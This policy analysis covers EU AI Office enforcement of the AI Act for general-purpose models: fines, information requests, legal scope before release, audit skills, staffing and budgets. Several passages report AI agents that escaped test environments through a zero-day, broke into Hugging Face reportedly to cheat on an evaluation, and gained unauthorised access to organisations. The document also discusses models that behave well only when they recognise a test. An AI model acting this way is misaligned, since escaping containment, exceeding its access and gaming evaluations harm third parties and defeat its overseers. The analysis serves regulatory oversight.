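*Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is the same whether the company breaks its substantive duties, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, fails to carry out a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation.

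Christoph, writing for Lawfare, gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that ignore information requests or deny access. This seems to be a mistake. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance vendor's guide, explains that the lower tier is for misleading information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk products. Article 101 has no lower tier. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would be more than €9 billion, so a 1% limit would cut the company's maximum fine for refusing access by two-thirds.

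Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the Commission's file, including material the company itself may not see, but not the Commission's internal documents. If the case depends on a test, these experts will look for flaws in the test. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The AI Office therefore has to record its tests well enough for a hostile expert to check them.

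### How the Commission has used these powers

News reports give different dates for the first requests, apparently because there were several rounds. Mätzler's date of 24 August fits the Euractiv article of 26 August, which reported that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Later articles mention October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems.

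The August requests were about general safety practices. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not send these questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

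The October requests concerned two incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) calls this the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

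Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). This shows that its staff can identify gaps in a company's account. Those gaps probably didn't yet allow them to order a compliance evaluation, because the companies had provided the documents voluntarily.

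In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the companies' answers to these formal questions are still inadequate, the AI Office will have a much stronger case for testing.

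As of early December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It had therefore not evaluated either company's models under Article 92, and no such evaluation is publicly known for any other provider.

The Commission may open formal proceedings before it tests a model. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Such proceedings can end in a fine, and the Commission can conduct them without evaluating a model. That might be reasonable for these incidents, because the main issue is how the companies contained their models during testing, and server logs and interviews would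 probably reveal more about that than new tests would. But the first big enforcement case under the Act could then rest almost entirely on documents.

The pace isn't unusual for the Commission. Christoph recalls that it opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect for large platforms in August 2023, and that none of its early cases under the Act led to a fine in the first year. But frontier models change faster than social networks. Between the first requests in August and the spokesperson's statement in December, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and AISI tested it.

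### Whether the Act covers a model before release

The models in the summer incidents were being tested when they attacked other organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies in that situation, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the incidents as a test of that question.

According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the AI Act, read narrowly, doesn't cover testing before a model is released, because of how the Act defines its scope. It applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research, and it exempts research activities more generally. There is also a decent policy argument for this reading. Companies test models partly to discover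 dangerous behaviour, and they might test less if every bad result could lead to a Commission case.

On the wide reading, the companies were already providers of models with systemic risk and had to manage the dangers of their development work. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of such models, as well as from their release and use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

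The preamble to the Act gives the wide reading some further support. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that a model can count as placed on the market when the developer builds it into one of its own systems and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. So the Act may already cover an unreleased frontier model that a company uses for its everyday work. It is less clear that a model in a test environment has been put into service.

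The wide reading seems stronger on whether a company neglected its duties, because the word "development" in Article 55 would otherwise have little purpose. But Article 92 only allows the AI Office to evaluate a "general-purpose AI model", and the definition of that term excludes models still in research. The Commission might therefore be able to fine a company for carelessness with an unreleased model but have no right to test it. The Court of Justice would have to settle this.

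Once a company releases the model, the AI Office can ask what happened during testing. That would be too late for anyone harmed by a model that escaped its test environment. This timing also leaves the AI Office with little power over models that companies keep for themselves, such as the three unreleased ones Anthropic disclosed in December.

A company may supply a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic has done with Claude Mythos. In EU product law, supplying a product commercially for use in the EU generally counts as making it available on the market, even if the product is free. A single customer in the EU would therefore probably be enough to bring the model under the Act, and the AI Office could demand the same access as for a public model. If the model has no customers in the EU, the AI Office probably has to ask the company to grant access voluntarily.

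## The work, skills and staff that model audits require

Once a company has to give the AI Office access to its model, the office needs staff who can use that access. Testing the hypothetical company's claim that its model solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges would involve roughly eight jobs, and few people have the skills for more than two or three of them.

| Job | Main skill | How hard it is to find |
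|---|---|---|
| Scoping the audit | Knowledge of both the risk and the AI Act | Hard |
| Negotiating access | Experience of running large models | Hard |
| Building a secure test environment | Security and infrastructure engineering | Moderate |
| Elicitation | Long hands-on work with frontier models | Very hard |
| Running the tests for each risk | Expertise in that risk | Moderate for hacking, very hard for weapons |
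| Comparing the model with people | Design of experiments | Moderate |
| Analysing the results | Statistics and patient reading of logs | Moderate |
| Writing a report that holds up in court | Enforcement law and technical writing | Easy for the law, harder for the combination |

The last column is a rough judgement with some evidence behind it. Christoph describes the AI Office unit for models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of independent evaluators who could assess such models as even smaller. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that most staff in the AI Safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. So the unit is probably best prepared for hacking tests.

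### Scoping and access

Scoping means turning a general worry, such as whether a model is dangerous in the hands of hackers, into a question that a test can answer. An example is whether the model, with its safeguards off and 60 hours per attempt, can break into a fully patched company network. With a question this specific, the AI Office can plan the test and knows what to demand from the developer: a version of the model without safeguards and enough capacity for long runs.

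The person who writes that question has to know which results would matter both legally and technically. Someone who knows only the law may ask for a result no test can produce, while a hacker with no interest in the law may run an impressive test that has no bearing on the company's legal duties. Either way, the AI Office could spend months on an audit and get nothing it can use.

Negotiating access involves lawyers, but it is mostly an engineering job. The company's engineers know their own system, so the regulator needs staff who can tell when an offer is worse than it sounds. For example, a company might offer the right model through an interface that cuts off long answers, or without the software tools that its own testers use. An AI Office team that missed this would mistake the interface's limits for the model's.

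The AI Office is still working out what access evaluators should have. In late November it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should see training data, internal monitoring systems and incident records, and whether companies should tell them in advance about new training methods. It also asks how evaluators could widen the scope of an assessment halfway through, and how to settle disputes over such changes. The questions are sensible but a little late, since the enforcement powers took effect four months earlier.

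### A secure test environment

The test environment is the set of computers that the model uses during the audit. For a hacking test, this includes the network that the model attacks. Engineers have to build the environment so that the model can do everything the test requires and nothing else.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July, models being evaluated at OpenAI escaped through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation. If that happened during an AI Office audit, the regulator would have caused the kind of incident it is supposed to prevent. Europe has many good security engineers, but very few have had to contain software that tries to escape.

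Testers also need enough capacity to run long tests in parallel. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs on AISI's Zero Energy network, with a median time of 42.6 hours. Doing 11 runs of that length one after another would take almost three weeks. To finish in a few days, testers need about a dozen identical copies of the network and must reset each copy perfectly between runs. They also need someone to check the starting conditions, which even AISI got wrong.

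If the AI Office holds a copy of the model's weights, it also has to protect them from theft, perhaps by foreign intelligence services. Testing on the company's servers avoids most of that burden, but the office's engineers then have to check that the company can't watch the test or secretly change the model.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is probably the hardest job to fill. The tester runs the model on a few tasks and reads the failed attempts to find out why they failed. The model may have refused, run out of time, used a tool wrongly or failed to keep track of what it had already tried. The tester then changes the prompt, repairs the tool or allows more time, and reruns the tasks. The tester repeats this until further changes stop raising the score.

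Testers have to judge when to stop. Suppose the hypothetical model's score rises from 34 to 60 after a week of this work, to 71 after two weeks and to 73 after three. An experienced tester might reasonably conclude that the score is levelling off, but a colleague who had worked on similar models might know that a different way of managing the model's memory would raise it to 100. People learn this by working with the latest models every day, which mostly happens at the AI companies and a handful of specialist groups.

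When testers elicit a model's abilities poorly, its score is low but looks normal. An inexperienced team at the AI Office could therefore repeat the company's tests, get the same score of 34 and confirm a false claim.

### Tests for the four risks in the Code

Under the Code of Practice, companies must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each risk needs different experts, since even a very good hacker is of little help in judging a model's advice on growing a virus.

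Cyber offence is the easiest of the four to test, because the model either gets into the network or doesn't. The AI Office still needs professional penetration testers to design realistic targets and to tell whether the model found a new route or repeated a published one. Without them, a team would tend to use old public challenges, whose solutions the model may have seen in training.

Testers cannot ask a model to help build a weapon and then see if the weapon works, so they use substitutes such as expert questions, planning tasks, or laboratory work with harmless organisms. The team needs a virologist or chemist who knows which steps amateurs usually get wrong. Some of that knowledge is secret, so these experts may need a security clearance. People without this expertise can tell that an answer sounds right, but not whether it would work. They might be alarmed by a fluent summary of a textbook,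 or overlook a short tip about storage that solves the hardest problem.

Loss of control covers models that deceive their users, resist correction or act outside their instructions. Machine-learning researchers test for this by building situations in which a model has a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. The situations have to be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Few people have much practice at this, and most of them already work for AI companies or small research groups. A team without that experience could easily certify a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

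Testing a model for harmful manipulation requires experiments to find out whether conversations with it change what people believe or do, compared with, for example, reading a leaflet. Europe has many social scientists who can design such a study, so skill is less of a problem than time. The team has to recruit participants, get ethical approval and comply with data protection law. It could save time by having other models rate how persuasive the text is, but text that seems persuasive can fail to change people's minds.

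### Comparing the model with people

Test designers want a human baseline, a score from people doing the same tasks under similar conditions, because a model's score means little on its own. A model that solves 34 of the 226 challenges is a competent assistant if a skilled student would solve 20 in the same time, but a serious weapon if the best professional teams would solve 30.

Human baselines take a lot of expert time. AISI's figure of 20 human hours for The Last Ones was only an estimate. Having ten professionals attempt one task of that length would take 200 person-hours, or five working weeks. An estimate takes much less time and is good enough for many purposes, but the company's lawyers could reasonably ask where it came from.

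Tests for biological risks usually compare two groups of people, one working with the model and one without it, to measure how much the model helps. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a laboratory task with ordinary internet access, and the AI Office wants to detect a rise to 40% with the model's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about 80 people in each group. Finding 160 suitable volunteers and supervising them in a laboratory is a large project. With ten people per group, the study would probably find no clear effect even if the model doubled the success rate.

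Some audits don't need a comparison with human performance. If a model breaks into a well-defended network, the AI Office has little need to know how long a human would have taken. The comparison matters most when a model's results are middling, and in audits of weapons risks, where the harm depends on what the model adds to what people can already do.

### Analysis and the report

Long tests produce a lot of text. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy, at a median of 15.4 hours, add up to something like 185 hours of commands, errors and reasoning. To explain the result, the AI Office needs analysts to go through this text, with software to help them, and check that each success was genuine and each failure was the model's own. A model may have succeeded by exploiting a mistake in the setup, or failed because a server crashed halfway through. The AI Office then needs statisticians to work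 out how much of the result could be due to chance.

The final report has to convince people who want it to be wrong, so it must identify the exact version of the model, the settings, the tools and every run, including failed ones, and disclose the test's weaknesses. The Commission's workshop will also discuss how reports should handle passages that a company wants removed, for example by stating that text has been removed and whether this affects the conclusions.

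Of the skills that audits require, the Commission has only legal skill in abundance. Christoph points out that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act could draw on years of experience with EU competition law. The Commission will have difficulty finding people who can explain a failed elicitation attempt to a judge. If they explain it badly, the Commission could lose the case despite a correct finding about a dangerous model.

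### How long an evaluation takes

AISI spent five months working on Zero Energy and four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The model now does most of the work during a test, and people spend their time preparing for it.

The amount of work each audit takes therefore depends on how often testers can reuse what they have built. If four people worked full-time on Zero Energy for the five months, building it took about 88 person-weeks. The figure of four is a guess, and it leaves out the help from SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI tested three models on the network, which works out to about 29 person-weeks of construction per model. If it tested 12 models, that would fall to about seven.

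But tests become less useful as models improve. Two of the three models got into Zero Energy in every completed run, so AISI can no longer use the network to tell which of two strong models is better at hacking. It could make the network harder to break into, for instance by adding active defenders, but that would take more construction work. An audit team therefore has to keep building new tests, even in a year when it audits very few models.

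Budgets are a cruder measure of effort. AISI began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures reported in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI's budget also covers research unrelated to particular audits, so dividing it by the number of models tested wouldn't give the cost of an audit. The budget does suggest that a government serious about testing should expect to fund an institution, not just a few projects.

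The AI Office's call for participants leaves open how long an outside evaluator should stay at a company, mentioning continuous, fixed-term and periodic assessments as possibilities. A continuous presence at even five companies would need a very different staff from a four-week visit after each release.

### How many models there are to audit

Article 52 of the AI Act, in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission doesn't appear to have published one yet, so the number of these models has to come from outside estimates.

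Epoch AI compiled the best public list, which runs to about mid-2025. It includes 33 models from 12 developers that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, so these three companies made more than half. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that are probably below that threshold but might not be.

Some of these figures are rough, because Epoch AI often estimated a model's training computation from its benchmark scores when the developer revealed too little about the training. In tests on models whose training computation was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

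Still, the list suggests that developers release roughly 15 such models a year. It includes 33 models released over about two and a quarter years, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. Without the five from Chinese and Saudi developers, which may never have been on sale in the EU, the rate is about 12 a year.

The rate has probably risen since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's count was 33 in mid-2025, so the forecast would mean 20 to 78 new models a year. It covers models worldwide, so the EU figure should be somewhat lower.

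Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) looks at a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations. It projects that the number of models above this threshold will rise from 10 by 2026 to about 30 by the start of 2027, or about 20 new ones in a year. Its cautious scenario has only about 10 in total by 2027, and its aggressive one about 80. The middle projection of 30 may be too high, because it depends on training runs continuing to grow quickly, and Kaplan says that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26.

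The number of providers is easier to guess. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules, counted 29 signatories of the Code in February 2026, but a company can sign without having a model with systemic risk. Epoch AI's count of 12 developers is a better guide, although some of the 12 have fallen behind and other developers may have joined the group. It seems plausible that there will be roughly 10 to 15 providers in late 2026 and that a few of them will account for most of the audit work.

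The number of audits depends almost as much on what counts as a new model as on how many companies there are. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-R1 as part of DeepSeek-V3 because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. It acknowledges that some of these variants could be important in their own right, and for an auditor they can be. GPT-6.2 Astra got into Zero Energy in about a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra needed, so an auditor who relied on the older result would have been out of date, whether or not OpenAI trained the newer model from scratch. If the AI Office tests every major update, 30 audits a year is a fairly modest assumption.

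### A staffing estimate

With these figures it is possible to estimate the staff needed:

Staff = (models a year × risk areas × person-weeks per area) ÷ working weeks per person + fixed staff

Any person-week figure for one risk area has to be an assumption. Twelve person-weeks would give three people four weeks, with one person-week for scoping and access, three for adapting the test environment, four for elicitation, one for running the tests, two for analysis and one for the report. Sixteen would allow a second round of testing on the product as customers get it, with its safeguards on. Twenty would also cover a comparison with human experts, though a much smaller one than the study with 160 volunteers.

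Forty working weeks per person is another assumption. It leaves 12 weeks a year for holidays, illness, training and meetings.

The AI Office needs its fixed staff however many models it audits. The largest group builds new tests. If each major test takes 88 person-weeks, the guess for Zero Energy, then building one new test a year in each of four risk areas takes about nine people, and building two in each takes about 18. The numbers for infrastructure, law and management are guesses. That work includes following up tips, since Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models.

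| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models a year | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Risk areas | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Person-weeks per area | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| **Testing staff** | **14.4** | **32** | **75** |
| Building new tests | 9 | 18 | 22 |
| Infrastructure and security | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Lawyers and case handlers | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Management and support | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **34** | **68** | **125** |

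The low case uses Epoch AI's past rate, excluding the Chinese and Saudi models. The middle case uses the low end of the range implied by the Centre for the Governance of AI's forecast. The high case counts some major updates separately and adds a fifth risk area in case a new danger emerges. All three exclude staff who read companies' reports, deal with copyright or supervise AI systems.

The low total is close to the 36 people Stan counted in the AI Safety unit in July, but not all of those staff can spend their time on audits. The middle case would need almost twice as many people.

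Since the testing term is a product, doubling any one of its first three inputs doubles the result. What matters is how uncertain each input is. Starting from the middle case, with its 32 testers, and changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Plausible range | Testing staff |
|---|---|---|
| Models a year | 12 to 78 | 19 to 125 |
| Person-weeks per area | 8 to 30 | 16 to 60 |
| Risk areas | 4 to 5 | 32 to 40 |
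| Working weeks per person | 44 to 36 | 29 to 36 |

The answer depends most on the number of models tested. The AI Office also has the most control over this input, because the Act doesn't require it to test every model. The second most important input is the number of person-weeks per audit, for which the evidence is weakest. Eight person-weeks might be realistic if software takes over much of the testing, but an audit could easily take 30 if the company contests every request for access.

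The estimate is probably too low in one respect, because it treats testers as interchangeable. The low case has between three and four testers for each risk area. If two of the biological weapons experts leave for better-paid jobs, the hacking experts can't do their work, and the AI Office can't complete a full audit of any model until it hires replacements.

Releases also tend to come in bunches. A team of that size would need a bit more than three weeks for each model, even with everyone working on it at once. If three companies released models in the same month, the last one would wait about ten weeks for its results. By then its developer might have released a newer version. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra. To avoid such queues, the AI Office would have to employ more people than its average workload over the year requires and accept that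 some would be less busy in quiet months, when they could build tests.

### The demands for 160 and 200 staff

Public calls for staff exceed all three totals. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, called for over 200 people by the end of 2025. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, helped negotiate the AI Act as his political group's shadow rapporteur. His figure covers the two units that implement the Act (AI Safety, and Regulation and Compliance), so it includes a lot of work other than audits.

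Voss takes the number from the enforcement team of 200 that Virkkunen had promised for the Digital Services Act by the same date, rather than calculating it from a workload. He argues that the AI rules deserve the same ambition. He also points to the UK, whose institute had over 150 staff when only around 30 people at the AI Office were working on the AI Act. This comparison is a bit unfair, since it sets a whole research institute against part of an office. But as Voss notes, the UK institute had no law to enforce, whereas the AI Office needs lawyers and case handlers as well as testers.

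He does give a reason for thinking that the most advanced models will need most of the staff. The AI Office has to understand every systemic risk, the market and the law, and keep up with the technology. Most of a staff of 200 would be more than 100 people, which falls between the middle and high cases.

The other figure comes from Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter on verification. Christoph reports that Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He doesn't explain how it arrived at that number. If 60 of the 160 read documents, handled copyright and talked to companies, 100 would be left for audits. That is enough for the middle case, with a good margin for busy months, but not for the high case.

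By 2030 there may also be many more models. Suppose the AI Office wanted to test 78 a year, the top of the range for the years up to 2028. If each model took 20 person-weeks in each of five risk areas, the office would need 195 testers, not counting lawyers. Even 200 people in the two units would then be too few to audit every model. For about 20 models a year, though, Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff looks sufficient and perhaps generous, provided that enough of them can do the elicitation and the weapons tests.

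## How many people the EU and national enforcers have

According to a Commission official cited by Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in the AI Safety unit and 34 in the Regulation and Compliance unit. About half of the staff worked in these two units, which supervise models, and about a quarter worked in the AI Safety unit, which would test them.

People use very different numbers for the size of the EU's AI regulator. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), published on a Czech website, describes 36 officials as regulating AI across the whole EU. That is roughly the size of the AI Safety unit alone, so it leaves out the compliance unit and every national authority. Quoting the total of 145 instead overstates the regulator's size.

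### The AI Office as a whole

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 80 | Additional staff promised for implementing the AI Act |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Everyone in the AI Office, including about 30 people working on the Act |
| 2025 | Reportedly more than 125 | Everyone in the AI Office |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Everyone in the AI Office |
| July 2026 | 145 | Everyone in the AI Office |

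The 2023 and 2024 numbers come from Voss, and the June 2026 number comes from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Agence Europe reported.

Between December 2024 and July 2026 the Office grew by about 60 people, or 70%. If Voss's group of 30 roughly matches the two supervisory units, the number working on the AI Act seems to have risen from about 30 to 72 over the same period, so about 42 of the 60 extra people went into supervision. That would mean the Commission has favoured enforcement more than is apparent from the totals.

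It is less clear whether the Commission has kept its promise of 80 additional staff. Two and a half years after the promise, the two units had 72 people, some of whom probably worked at the Commission before it was made. Voss complained in 2024 that the Commission's staff count seemed to include people working on areas such as international coordination and AI for societal good. If those people count towards the 80, the Commission has probably kept its promise, but their work doesn't help with testing models.

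### The AI Safety unit

The published staff numbers for the AI Safety unit differ slightly. The combined figure for both units comes from a Cypriot news report, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The September figure comes from a New York Times article that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises.

| Date | AI Safety | Regulation and Compliance | Both units | Source |
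|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Over 40 | – | – | Virkkunen, in Agence Europe |
| July 2026 | 38 | 34 | 72 | Commission official, in Soares |
| July 2026 | 36 | – | – | Stan |
| Late July 2026 | – | – | 71 | Politis |
| September 2026 | About 40 | – | – | New York Times, in Uuk |

A couple of people joining or leaving could explain the difference between 36 and 38, or between 71 and 72. Virkkunen's "over 40" is harder to reconcile with the 38 that a Commission official gave about a month later. The unit may have lost a few people, or she may have counted people the official didn't, such as experts on loan from national governments. The unit probably has between 36 and a little over 40 people, and it didn't grow noticeably in the two months after the enforcement powers took effect.

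The unit's headcount of 40 is the best starting point for judging audit capacity, but it is still too high. Virkkunen said a majority of the unit had technical backgrounds, which could mean anything from 21 people to nearly all of them. Those people also read model reports, talk to companies about compliance and follow up on incidents.

If 30 of the 40 are technical and spend half their time on testing, the AI Office has the equivalent of 15 full-time testers. That is just enough to run the tests in the low case of the staffing estimate, which needs 14.4 testers. But the low case also needs another 13 people to build new tests and maintain a secure test environment, and nobody would be left to do that. If the technical staff spent only a quarter of their time on testing, the Office would have the equivalent of seven or eight testers. Both shares are guesses, but even a generous guess gives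 a number well below 38.

Legal staff are less of a constraint. The low case needs five lawyers and case handlers, the middle case needs eight, and the compliance unit has 34 people. The unit has plenty of other work, including coordinating with 27 member states, but the Commission could probably staff a few audit cases from it without hiring.

The AI Office also gets some help from outside its own staff. Virkkunen mentioned the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a cybersecurity unit in the same Commission department as the AI Office. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. ENISA and the cybersecurity unit have their own work, so they might help with an occasional hacking test but are unlikely to act as a permanent audit team.

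### The 53 posts for supervising AI systems

In early November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the AI Office planned to hire another 53 people. They would handle new tasks under the Digital Omnibus, mainly supervising AI systems that the Act had so far left to national authorities.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus two weeks later. In the accompanying financial statement, published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, only 38 of them new. The AI Office planned to fill the other 15 by moving existing staff.

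| Posts | Number | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Existing officials | 5 | New enforcement tasks |
| Existing contract agents with legal and procedural skills | About 5 | New enforcement tasks |
| Existing contract agents | 3 | Setting up and running an EU sandbox |
| Existing IT and administrative staff | 2 | Case-handling and registration software |
| New external staff | 38 | New enforcement tasks |

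A regulatory sandbox lets companies develop and try out new AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The AI Office expects to have the EU version running in 2028.

The plan lists none of the 15 existing staff as model testers, and the Commission didn't say how many of the 38 new posts are technical and how many are legal. The work includes examining training data and source code of high-risk systems, supervising tests in real-world conditions, handling complaints and incidents, and imposing penalties. Some of this work takes serious technical skill, but most of it concerns finished products.

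The 53 posts come with a lot of new work, so the AI Office can't simply count them as extra capacity for auditing models. The Commission argues, with some reason, that supervising systems and evaluating models will support each other. Someone who spends a month examining ChatGPT will learn a lot about the OpenAI model underneath it, and the same secure computers could serve both kinds of test.

In the same statement, the Commission described current staff levels as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", which already included general-purpose models. The Commission apparently thought it had enough people to supervise them, nine months before it could demand access to one. Christoph reports that Pour Demain disagreed. The low case of the staffing estimate also suggests that the Commission was too optimistic, unless it planned to test very few models.

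The AI Office's exclusive competence over these systems has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, but there was no sign of the new staff by then. Moving 15 people to this work also leaves gaps elsewhere, because existing staff were already fully occupied with the AI Act, as the Commission acknowledged.

### Whether the 38 and the 40 are the same posts

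The EU appears to have announced two separate rounds of AI Office hiring in July 2026. The Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people" (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, ABC News, 2026), and the European Commission invited applications for about 40 jobs during 2027 (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). Together, these hires would more than double the staff of the two supervisory units, from 72 people to about 150.

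That sum is probably wrong. The 38 are almost certainly the new posts from the Omnibus, because Soares describes them as staff to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", the same words used in the financial statement of November 2025. The AI Safety unit also happened to have 38 staff that month, which makes the press reports even easier to misread.

The approximately 40 jobs also seem to be largely these same posts, with the number rounded. Both announcements describe AI Act enforcement posts that depend on the EU's 2027 budget and would go mainly to contract agents, who work for the Commission on fixed contracts. If the Commission had planned nearly 80 new enforcement posts, it would have had good reason to announce the larger number, because critics often call the Office understaffed.

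The match isn't perfect, however. The budget notes behind the 53 posts list 43 contract agents and five seconded national experts, who are civil servants on loan from member states. Ten of these 48 were to come from existing staff. If all ten are contract agents, the 38 new posts are for 33 contract agents and five national experts, whereas the Commission's call is for about 40 contract agents. The call also includes evaluating general-purpose models among the possible tasks, while the Omnibus posts are for supervising systems. The Commission hasn't explained how the two numbers relate. It may have added a few posts, allowed for people leaving, or decided to use some of the Omnibus posts for models.

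#### How many are technical

The call has four profiles: technology specialist, legal officer, operations specialist and paralegal. Only technology specialists would test models, and the Commission doesn't say how many it wants. It would get ten if it hired equal numbers for each profile, or 20 if half the posts went to technology specialists, although some of those 20 might join the compliance unit or work mostly on AI systems.

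The technology profile covers people who evaluate models, attack their safeguards or study chemical and biological risks, but also project managers, compliance specialists, forecasters and economists who study AI adoption. A forecaster could help the AI Office decide which models to test first, but couldn't run the tests. So 20 technology specialists might include only ten or so who do hands-on testing.

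Ten more testers would raise the estimate of 15 full-time testers to 25 if they only did testing, or to 20 if they also shared the unit's other work. Both figures are below the 32 testers in the middle case.

#### How many the Commission has filled

Applications for the jobs closed on 8 September 2026, but the jobs will only become available during 2027, so the Commission had presumably filled none of them by early December 2026. It will keep the applications in a database and search it whenever a job opens. It reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on budget negotiations.

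The financial statement for the Omnibus was based on an earlier start, with six months of salaries in 2026. The Commission hasn't published how many of those posts it has filled, but the headcounts don't suggest a large intake. The total was more than 140 in June and 145 in July, and the AI Safety unit still had about 40 people in September.

The Office's first recruitment round also suggests that it can take a long time to get a tester into an announced post. The Commission opened its first call for technology specialists in March 2024 and was still recruiting from it nine months later, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024).

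In summer 2026 the Commission separately advertised for one legal officer in the compliance unit (European Commission, *Make a difference*, 2026). Adding up job advertisements could easily overstate growth, because some vacancies are for replacements.

### The budget

The Commission doesn't appear to publish what it now spends each year on supervising models. The best-known budget figure for the AI Office, €46.5 million, is an early one that covers the whole Office. Spending on supervision would also be hard to work out from the EU budget, because the money for AI Office staff and projects comes from several budget lines that also pay for other things.

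The costs of the Omnibus tasks are much clearer. The statement published by the Council of the European Union gives these estimates in millions of euros:

| | 2026 | 2027 | After 2027, apparently per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials and their administrative costs | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| External staff and their administrative costs | 2.64 | 6.28 | 7.28 |
| Projects | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| **Total** | **4.11** | **7.75** | **8.25** |

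The 2026 total is lower mainly because it covers external staff for only half the year. These sums also include the cost of existing staff who move to the new tasks. The Commission planned to take the money from its Digital Europe programme, which funds digital technology. In 2027 most of it would come from the part of the programme that supports AI, so paying for the AI Office's extra supervisors would leave less money for AI projects.

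In the estimates for 2027, salaries for the 48 external staff total €4.86 million, or about €101,000 each, and the five officials cost about €188,000 each. These budget averages include the Commission's costs as an employer, so they are higher than what the staff earn.

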